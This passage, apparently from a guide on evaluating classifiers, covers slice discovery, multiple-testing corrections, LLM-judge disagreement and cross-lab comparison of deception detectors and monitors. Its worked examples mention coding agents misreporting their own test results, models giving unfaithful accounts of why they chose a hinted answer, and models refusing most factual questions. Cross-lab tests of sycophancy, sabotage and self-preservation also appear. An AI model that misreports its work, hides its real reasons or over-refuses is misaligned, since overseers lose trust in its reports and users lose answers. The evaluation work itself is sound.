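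A category of errors is more useful if it suggests a cause that researchers can test. Bazaid and Zubiaga also ran GPT-5.6 Terra with a gender-neutral definition of sexism, and 22 of the 115 false positives in the corresponding group were criticisms of men. The annotators had been asked only about sexism against women, so the prompt was a likely cause. With the annotators' definition, only one of the 89 false positives was a criticism of men. But the total number of false positives on the test set fell by only about 13%, so most of the over-flagging had other causes.

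They also tested whether most models did worst on the Egyptian comments because that test set had a different mix of contested and unanimous comments. They took each model's error rate at each level of agreement across all three dialects, then calculated the macro-F1 it would get on each dialect if only the mix differed. GPT-5.6 Terra's Egyptian score was 0.073 below its average on the other two dialects, while differences in the mix accounted for at most 0.027 for any model. This check is useful for any slice with a low score, including slices of AI transcripts, since a slice can look difficult just because annotators disagreed about more of its items.

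The remaining gap may exist because the models understand Egyptian Arabic less well or because the Egyptian annotators applied a different standard. Each dialect had its own annotators, so the data can't separate these explanations. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators label some of the same comments.

### Limits of the coded errors

One weakness that Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge is that they coded only errors, so nobody knows how often GPT-5.6 Terra misclassifies comments that give religious advice. The 35 false positives would be alarming if the test set contained 40 such comments, but much less so if it contained 300. The test set may well contain many of these comments, because the researchers chose videos about subjects such as the hijab, marriage and women's work.

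Only one person did the coding, so there is no measure of how reliable the categories are. This matters because some categories seem to follow the majority label. The coder put comments about modesty that most annotators had called harmless under "religious or modesty prescription", and those that most had called sexist under "modesty policing". The two groups may differ in tone, but a second coder who couldn't see the votes would have shown whether the text alone supports the distinction.

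Thresholds may also explain part of the contrast between the models. Bazaid and Zubiaga left the encoders' threshold at 0.5, and lowering it would have produced more false positives and fewer false negatives without changing what the encoders had learned. The categories are better evidence of a real difference, because the encoders correctly cleared dozens of comments about religion and gender roles that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged.

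### Models didn't know which comments were contested

If a model could recognise contested comments, a company could send those to a person and let the model decide the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that none of their models could reliably recognise them. They used AUROC to measure how well each model ranked contested comments above unanimous ones. The best score was 0.67, compared with 0.59 on the same comments for a model that only counts words. GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.54 and 0.62, even when they asked it how many of the three annotators would call the comment sexist.

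Training the encoders on the annotators' vote shares usually brought their predictions closer to the votes (in Manhattan distance) on contested comments, but further away on unanimous ones. The encoders had mostly become less confident about both kinds of comment, so an evaluator still needs people's votes to find out which items they disagree about.

### Searching for slices automatically

Reading errors takes time, and a person may overlook a pattern spread over thousands of items. Slice discovery methods automate part of the search. Most of them follow similar steps:

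1. A neural network turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors.
2. An algorithm looks for groups of items that are close together and have a high error rate.
3. A person or a language model describes what the items in each group have in common.
4. The evaluator collects new items that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

Suppose a deception detector misses 40 lies, and 15 of them have similar vectors. The evaluator reads these 15 and sees that in each one a coding agent misreports the results of its own tests. The evaluator would describe the group as "false reports by coding agents about their own tests", then collect perhaps 60 new lies of this kind and see how many the detector catches.

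An early method, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, uses the vectors from the last hidden layer of the model under test. It places a "spotlight" at some point among the vectors and gives each item a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The algorithm adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is. The total weight must stay above a minimum, such as 2% or 5% of the dataset, because otherwise the spotlight would shrink to the worst error. To find another weak area, the algorithm reduces the losses of the items the spotlight has already covered and starts again.

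On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had learned sentiment only from English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish reviews as negative. d'Eon and colleagues also found that the individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. One complained that a CD was a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. An evaluator who reads only the highest-loss examples may therefore learn more about errors in the labels than about the model.

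*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses vectors from a network trained on both images and text. It groups items by their vectors, their labels and the classifier's predictions, so the items in a group tend to share the same kind of mistake. Because pictures and phrases have vectors in the same space, it can describe a group of pictures with the phrase closest to it.

To test such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice a model did badly on. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named it exactly in 35%. The researchers measured success by "precision at 10", the share of the ten most typical items in a discovered group that belong to the known slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a newer method, uses the same measure and still has Domino and the Spotlight as baselines.

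Eyuboglu and colleagues built their cases around three causes of high error. A slice may be rare in the training data, the model may rely on a misleading clue (such as a chest drain), or the slice may have unusually many wrong labels. When some items are contested, an automatic search may also just return the topics on which annotators disagree. An evaluator who has the votes can avoid this by searching only the unanimous items, or by comparing each group's error rate with the rate expected from its votes.

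### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A group of similar-looking errors can suggest a weakness that the model doesn't have. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were errors picked at random. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on.

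The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
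| Domino | 73% |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was small enough to be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and someone who acted on those might spend months collecting photographs that the model didn't need.

Descriptions that fitted a group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown matched the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. If a model misses 15 stop signs in the snow but detects 200 others in the snow, an algorithm could present the 15 as a group. The group would look consistent and wrongly suggest that snow causes the errors.

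Different people also saw different patterns in the same group. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot and all different for 30%. This study covers one image model and a small number of students, but it gives a good reason to have several people describe each group and to test every description.

### Generating new test cases

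The methods above can only find weaknesses that appear in the existing test set. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, developed for finding failures in language models, writes new questions as it searches. It starts from questions in an existing benchmark and alternates between trying new topics and making small changes to questions near earlier failures. When choosing which earlier question to build on, it scores each one by

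failures / tries + β × √(log(parent's tries) / tries)

where "tries" counts the new questions already built on it, "failures" counts those that the model got wrong, and "parent" is the question that it was itself built on. The first part favours areas where the model often fails, and the second favours areas with few tries so far. A larger β means more exploration.

ProbeLLM then has a language model describe what went wrong in each failure, and makes a vector from the question and the description together. Vectors made from questions alone would tend to group failures by topic, so two chemistry questions might end up together even if the model misread one and made an arithmetic error in the other.

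A language model describes each group using another prompt, which contains some typical failures, some from the edge of the group, and the most similar questions that the evaluated model got right. The correct answers help to show where the weakness stops. This partly addresses the stop-sign problem, because the description should be narrower if the evaluated model also answered similar questions correctly.

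ProbeLLM found 19 groups of failures in the model Llama 3.1 8B, averaging about 13 failures each, while failures from existing benchmarks formed only 4 groups, averaging 60. Between 32% and 51% of the failures it found in five models didn't fit into any group. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the sampled reference answers correct and gave the descriptions good ratings. But the students' descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study often fitted the examples well too, so good ratings don't replace a test on new questions.

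The error rates from such a search aren't reliable estimates of how often a model fails. Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of the questions wrong when ProbeLLM started from a general-knowledge benchmark, because ProbeLLM was looking for questions the model would get wrong.

It would also be difficult to use ProbeLLM on a deception detector. Huang and colleagues restricted it to questions with verifiable answers and left open-ended tasks for future work. A program could generate many transcripts in which an agent misreports a tool's result, because the label can be checked against the tool's output. It couldn't do this for lies about a model's hidden goals, because the transcripts alone wouldn't show whether the model was lying.

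### Patterns that arise by chance

A search through many slices will nearly always find some that appear related to the detector's errors by chance. If an evaluator tests 200 unrelated slices at the 5% significance level, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 will appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that none will is less than one in 10,000. Each of the ten could have a plausible explanation, such as "the detector struggles with transcripts that mention money".

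The simplest protection is to divide the items into a discovery set and a held-out set. The evaluator searches the discovery set freely, writes down the patterns they find, and tests only those patterns on the held-out set. If all ten chance findings go forward, each has about a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so on average only 0.25 of them will pass this test. The evaluator mustn't adjust the descriptions after looking at the held-out results. Transcripts made from the same prompt should also stay in the same set, or the held-out set will partly repeat the discovery set.

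Another protection is to demand stronger evidence when testing more slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole analysis. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of L slices, meaning the probability of a difference at least that large if the slice had no relation to the errors. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank r for which

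p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / L

and report the slices ranked 1 to r. Here q is the false discovery rate that the evaluator is willing to accept.

Suppose L is 200, q is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0014 and 0.004, with the rest well above their limits. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020, so the evaluator reports the first three slices. The fourth slice would look convincing by itself, but among 200 meaningless slices, about one would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower.

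### Comparing real properties with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate the number of chance findings by making up meaningless slices on purpose. Their method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It works as follows:

1. On the discovery set, calculate how much the error rate differs between items with each property and items without it.
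2. Make decoys by taking a property and shuffling its yes-or-no values among the items. A decoy has the same number of items as the real property but no connection to the errors.
3. Find the smallest difference at which the estimated share of chance findings is at most 10%.
4. Test the properties that reach this threshold on a held-out set. Report those where the difference has the same direction and is still at least 10 percentage points.

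JANUS estimates the share of chance findings by scaling the number of decoys that pass to the number of real properties. For example, suppose 8 of 40 properties and 3 of 200 decoys have a difference of at least 20 points. We would then expect 3 × 40/200 = 0.6 properties to pass by chance. That is 7.5% of the 8 that passed, so a threshold of 20 points is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 artificial questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up a code in a set of tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which described the same weakness with long chains of lookups.

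They then tried it on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, and confirmed no patterns. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 44% of the MuSiQue questions and 51% of the LongBench v2 questions wrong, so there were plenty of errors to explain. A search program called SliceLine did find groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85–93%. In one group, the questions had a shorter context, shared many words with it, and contained few names. An evaluator could easily have invented a reason why the model got so many of these questions wrong, even though the pattern was not confirmed.

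A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how such patterns can shrink on held-out data. Of the 34 properties tested, 20 had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery set. A high density of names stood out most from the decoys, with a difference of 36 points and a p-value of 0.008. The Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for all 34 tests raised the p-value to 0.28, and the difference was only 5 points on the held-out set.

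JANUS was no better than the standard procedure in these tests, though its decoys are easy to understand. With q at 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns on the artificial questions and none on the benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern could exist, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same held-out test. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better choice for an evaluator who can calculate p-values.

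The lack of confirmed patterns doesn't show that the model's errors on the benchmarks were random. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was around 36 points with the MuSiQue sample and 46 with the LongBench v2 sample. If a deception detector's error rate were 15 points higher on omissions than on other lies, that would be a serious weakness, but an analysis this small would usually miss it.

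Searching many slices therefore requires more data than testing one chosen in advance. Suppose the error rate is 55% on a slice and 40% elsewhere. An evaluator who tests only that slice needs about 170 items inside it and 170 outside for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. An evaluator who tests 200 slices, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false finding, needs about 440 of each for the same chance of detecting that difference.

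Patterns found by reading errors need the same checks, since a person who reads 200 mistakes has also compared many possible explanations without counting them. Repantis and colleagues require that any errors used to suggest properties come from outside both the discovery set and the held-out set. Dividing 100 deceptive transcripts three ways would leave too few in each part, so it is usually better to read all the errors, choose the two or three most important patterns, and collect new transcripts to test them. For the false reports by coding agents, the evaluator would collect about 60 new lies about test results and a similar number about other parts of the agents' work, then check whether the detector does worse on the first group.

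## Comparing classifiers tested by different research groups

An evaluator who tests several detectors on the same transcripts can compare their slices and errors directly. Someone who reads two papers usually can't. If one lab publishes an F1 of 0.81 for its deception detector and another publishes 0.79 for its own, the two tests may have differed in at least seven ways:

| What differs | Example | Can a reader correct for it? |
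|---|---|---|
| Definition | One lab counts only false statements, the other also counts misleading omissions | No, someone has to relabel the items |
| Items | Trivia questions or customer-service conversations | No, both detectors have to run on the same items |
| Base rate | Half of the transcripts are deceptive, or a tenth | Yes, from recall and the false positive rate |
| Who labels | Students, experts or a language model | No, someone has to relabel the items |
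| Unclear items | One lab drops them, the other gives them a label | Only with the detector's output on those items |
| Threshold | 0.5, or whatever gives a false positive rate of 1% | Only with the detector's score for each item |
| Averaging | F1 on the deceptive class, or macro-F1 | Yes, from the four counts |

A small difference in procedure can change the reported accuracy. Asad and colleagues dropped the answers labelled unclear, and the monitor they tested matched the volunteers' majority label on about 205 of the remaining 231 answers (89%). Suppose there were 40 unclear answers, a second lab gave each one a label, and the monitor matched half of those labels. The second lab would report an accuracy of 225/271 (83%) for the same monitor.

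### Three classifiers on the same reasoning

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, kept the items fixed and changed only the classifier. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint might say that a professor favoured answer B, for example, or that the model had chosen B earlier. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young called the model's written reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer, and used three classifiers to decide whether it did:

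- a text search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
- a pipeline that ran the same search, then gave the cases without a match to three language models, which voted
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer

The text search classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. Results for some of the models differed much more:

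| Model | Text search | Pipeline | Sonnet | Rank by pipeline | Rank by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 1st | 7th |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 2nd | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 4th | 5th |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 9th | 3rd |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12th | 12th |

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet ranged from 2.6 percentage points for Seed-1.6-Flash to 30.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The pipeline ranked Qwen3.5-27B first for faithful reasoning, but Sonnet ranked six models above it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is hard to say how well the rankings agree in general.

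The classifiers disagreed mainly about certain kinds of hint. For sycophancy hints, such as the professor's opinion, the pipeline's rate was 97.3%, Sonnet's was 53.9%, and kappa was only 0.06. For "grader" hints, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%, and kappa was 0.42.

Random mistakes can't explain the disagreement about sycophancy. There were 885 such cases in which the pipeline and Sonnet gave different answers. If the two were equally strict, each would have been the more generous one about half the time. In fact, the pipeline was more generous in 883 cases and Sonnet in two. McNemar's test, a standard test for two classifiers run on the same items, compares these numbers:

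χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (883 − 2)² / 885 = 877

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

### Mentioning a hint or depending on it

According to Young, the classifiers disagree because they measured different things. In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The text search classifies the reasoning as faithful because it finds a mention of the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis, not the professor's opinion, as the reason for its answer.

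Sonnet could also be the more lenient classifier. One model given a metadata hint wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". None of the search patterns matched this phrase, but Sonnet classified it as an indirect reference to the hint.

Young considers both standards defensible and doesn't call any of the classifiers correct. Sonnet's standard seems more useful for detecting deception, because Young included only cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. A model that credits its own analysis in those cases has probably given a false account of why it chose B. Mentioning the hint may be enough for other purposes, such as alerting a reviewer that the prompt contained one.

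The study has no human labels to show which classifier people would agree with. The text search's rates for the five kinds of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, but the reported overall rate is 74.4%, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent.

The reversed rankings may also partly reflect which hints worked on which models. If a model switched answers mostly because of sycophancy hints, the pipeline's and Sonnet's results for it would differ widely, even if both classifiers treated every model alike. Comparing the models on one kind of hint at a time would show how much of the reversal remains.

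Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's study found 94.8% using its pipeline and 74.8% using Sonnet as the classifier. The two studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the choice of classifier explains only part of the difference.

Young recommends applying at least two classifiers, publishing the full prompt for any judge, and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range is better than a single figure, but it covers only the classifiers that someone tried. A stricter judge could easily give a rate below 69.7%.

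### Judges with the same instructions

Language models can disagree even when they have identical instructions. The three judges that labelled 600 responses for Asad and colleagues used the same rubric as the monitor. Kappa between pairs of judges, counting the monitor as one, ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. The monitor's F1 on the deceptive class therefore depends on whose labels count as the truth:

| Labels used as the truth | Monitor's F1 |
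|---|---|
| Student volunteers, without unclear answers | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.59 |

The volunteers labelled a different sample, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Some of the disagreement between judges may also be about responses that people would have called unclear.

The monitor's F1 is lowest against Gemini's labels, mainly because Gemini was stricter about what counts as deception. The published agreement figures imply that Gemini flagged about 150 of the 600 responses, while the monitor flagged about 300, including nearly all of Gemini's. Asad and colleagues therefore describe their deception rates as upper bounds relative to stricter judges.

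The choice of judge can even reverse a statistically significant result. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three language models assess chatbots' answers to medical questions. In OLMo's assessments, a chatbot recommended seeing a doctor more often when patients wrote with little detail than when they wrote carefully. In Qwen's assessments of the same answers, it did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. A significance test can show that a difference is unlikely to come from the choice of answers, but not that another judge's assessments would produce the same difference.

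The average kappa between these judges was 0.118. Each pair agreed at least 96% of the time on whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, but two of the three kappas were 0.000 because the judges labeled nearly every answer "no". These judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the judges in Asad and colleagues' study agreed far better. Liu and colleagues' advice to use several judges and publish their agreement still seems sound for stronger models.

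*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that a judge can also give different ratings when it assesses the same text twice. Two groups that use the same judge should therefore share its saved labels. If each group ran the judge again, some of the apparent difference between their detectors could come from the judge.

### Choosing a judge when two answers are reasonable

Researchers usually choose an LLM judge by checking which one agrees best with people, but the result can depend on how they ask people for labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a person considers more than one answer reasonable. Most labelling tasks force that person to choose a single answer, so a person and a judge may choose differently even if both would mark the same answers as reasonable.

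Suppose people consider 20 of 100 transcripts clearly deceptive, 50 clearly honest and 30 reasonable to call either. When forced to choose, they label all 30 honest. Judge X has the same views, but labels the 30 deceptive when forced to choose. Judge Y thinks the 30 are clearly honest, and wrongly considers 10 of the 50 clearly honest ones deceptive.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's forced choices | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
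| Matches people on whether "deceptive" is a reasonable label | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

A company that wants to review every transcript that could reasonably be called deceptive should use judge X, but it would choose judge Y if it relied on a standard validation.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from forced choices alone how many people considered both answers reasonable. If 70% of people label a transcript honest, anywhere from none to all of them may have also considered "deceptive" reasonable. The problem disappears if the instructions tell people to answer "maybe" whenever both answers are reasonable.

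The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices, where people must pick a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' own method, which compares all the answers that people and judges consider reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By the researchers' own standard, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

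However, Guerdan and colleagues only had data in which people had to choose one answer, so they simulated the other answers people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour. For example, when a judge said that a summary wasn't fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the judge. If people rarely consider both answers reasonable, the best ordinary score for comparing label distributions works nearly as well as the new method. The 31% figure is a worst case, and nobody yet knows how much people's real answers would change the choice of judge.

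Checking this for a particular task doesn't have to take much extra labeling. In the simulations, asking for both kinds of answer on only 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item. Asad and colleagues gave their volunteers an "unclear" option, which partly serves this purpose but doesn't distinguish a response that could reasonably get either label from one that lacks the necessary facts.

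### Running every detector under every set of labels

Two groups can separate differences between their detectors from differences between their tests by crossing them. They would:

1. Fix both detectors, including their thresholds, before exchanging any data.
2. Exchange transcripts, labelling instructions and individual votes.
3. Run both detectors on both test sets and save the output for each item.
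4. Label both test sets under each group's rules, recording unclear items.
5. Calculate recall and the false positive rate for each combination, then convert the results to a common base rate.
6. Compare the detectors item by item and calculate an interval for the difference.
7. Report whether the same detector is better under both sets of labels and on each slice.

With two detectors, two test sets and two sets of labels, this gives eight results, of which the groups would normally have published two.

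Suppose that two labs, North and South, use the same 1,000 transcripts. Of these, 100 contain a false statement, another 100 contain only a misleading omission, and 800 contain neither. North labels only the false statements deceptive, while South also includes the omissions. The detectors flag these transcripts:

| | False statement (100) | Misleading omission (100) | Neither (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
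| North's detector | 85 | 10 | 16 |
| South's detector | 75 | 70 | 24 |

Under North's labels, North's detector has 85 true positives, 15 false negatives and 26 false positives, so its F1 is 170/211, or 0.81. Under South's labels, South's detector has 145 true positives, 55 false negatives and 24 false positives, for an F1 of 290/369, or 0.79. If each lab published only its own result, the detectors would look equally good. The crossed results are very different:

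| F1 | North's labels | South's labels | South's labels, converted to a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's detector | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| South's detector | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Each detector is clearly better under its own lab's labels. The base rate of deception is 10% under North's labels and 20% under South's, but adjusting South's results to a 10% base rate doesn't change which detector is better. The labs would have to report that the ranking depends on the definition of deception.

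They could still agree about what each detector does. North's detector catches 10 more false statements, while South's catches seven times as many omissions but raises eight more false alarms on the transcripts that contain neither. A company that knows which kinds of deception it cares about can use these figures to choose a detector without settling the definition of deception.

Converting to a common base rate assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same on new data. This assumption can be badly wrong. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found that false positive rates rose to impractical levels on data unlike the detector's training data. The labs may notice such changes if they run both detectors on both test sets.

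### Comparing detectors item by item

Testing both detectors on the same transcripts also makes small differences in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose two detectors have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88. If each was tested on its own 1,000 transcripts, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.4 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose both were tested on the same 1,000 transcripts and gave different answers on only 30, with the first detector right on 25 of these and the second on 5. The standard error is then about 0.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

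The labels are uncertain too, because other annotators might have voted differently. The labs can allow for both kinds of uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw 1,000 transcripts at random from the test set, allowing repeats. Keep transcripts made from the same prompt together.
2. Draw the same number of annotators as in the original group, again allowing repeats, and use all of each chosen person's votes.
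3. Work out the majority labels again and calculate the difference between the detectors' scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate interval.

The second step draws whole annotators rather than separate votes because a strict annotator tends to be strict about every transcript. This method works poorly with very small groups. With three annotators, one draw in nine will consist of the same person three times, so the interval is only a rough guide. The labs should also repeat the whole calculation under each set of labels, because resampling North's annotators shows how much their votes vary but not how the results would change under South's definition.

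### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. The tests covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The comparison was only partly crossed, because models from both labs faced the same tests but each lab designed and graded its own. OpenAI (2025) said that the labs weren't aiming for exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had different access to the other's.

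One test shows how a grader can distort a comparison between labs' models. OpenAI took 60 questions that models should refuse to answer and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automatic grader scored Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent errors, OpenAI concluded that most of this difference came from the grader's mistakes.

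In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader counted this as a success. Opus 4 recommended assessing all applicants by the same lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models, because it judged blunt refusals more accurately than tactful ones.

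A small difference in the grader's error rate can create a large apparent difference between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of these. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's acceptable answers and 6% of the second's, the measured failure rates will be 6.4% and 10.2%. Labs that share a grader should therefore have people check a sample of its decisions for each model separately. The sample should include answers the grader accepted, because some of them may be harmful answers it missed.

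The choice of items can also favour one lab's models. In another test, OpenAI took conversations that its testers had devised to make particular models disobey their instructions, and replayed them to the other models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI considered unsurprising because the conversations had targeted its own models. Anthropic similarly warns that different failure rates in its own audits may partly reflect how well the researchers found each model's weak points. Running both labs' items on both labs' models would help to show whether each model does better on the other lab's tests.

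Refusals raise the same difficulty as unclear labels. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and gave more false answers. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 27 of the other 90 wrong. The first model gives fewer false answers per question asked (12% versus 27%) but more per question answered (40% versus 30%). Two labs that agree on which answers are false could therefore rank the models in opposite orders if they use different error rates.

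### Secrecy, contamination and cost

Labs may be unable to exchange transcripts that contain customers' data or describe unreleased models, but they can exchange detectors. Each lab runs the other's detector on its private transcripts and returns the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each set of labels and each slice. This is harder if the detector is a probe, because a probe needs the model's activations. The lab that owns the model would have to record them and run the probe itself, and the probe would usually need retraining for a different model.

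An independent organisation could hold both labs' transcripts and detectors. OpenAI found its exchange with Anthropic fairly simple to run but thought more standardised tools would help, and it named the British and American government institutes as well placed to contribute. An independent evaluator would still need to apply both labs' definitions, because choosing one would favour the detector built for it.

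Shared tests also lose value once developers have seen them. A lab that receives another's transcripts may train its next detector on them, perhaps by accident, and the training data of a language model used as a judge may include published items and their labels. Freezing the detectors before the labs exchange transcripts protects only the first comparison. For later ones, the labs need new transcripts produced in the same way. If a detector does much better on the old transcripts than on the new ones, it has probably learned something specific to the old set.

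Relabelling with a language model is cheap. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each. Human annotators cost far more, because if a transcript takes five minutes to read, three annotators need 250 hours in total to relabel 1,000 transcripts under another lab's definition.

The labs can save most of that time if they only want to know which detector is more accurate. When both detectors give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example, annotators would need to label only the 30 transcripts on which the detectors disagree, which would take seven and a half hours. To estimate recall and false positive rates, the labs would also need labels for a random sample of the other 970.
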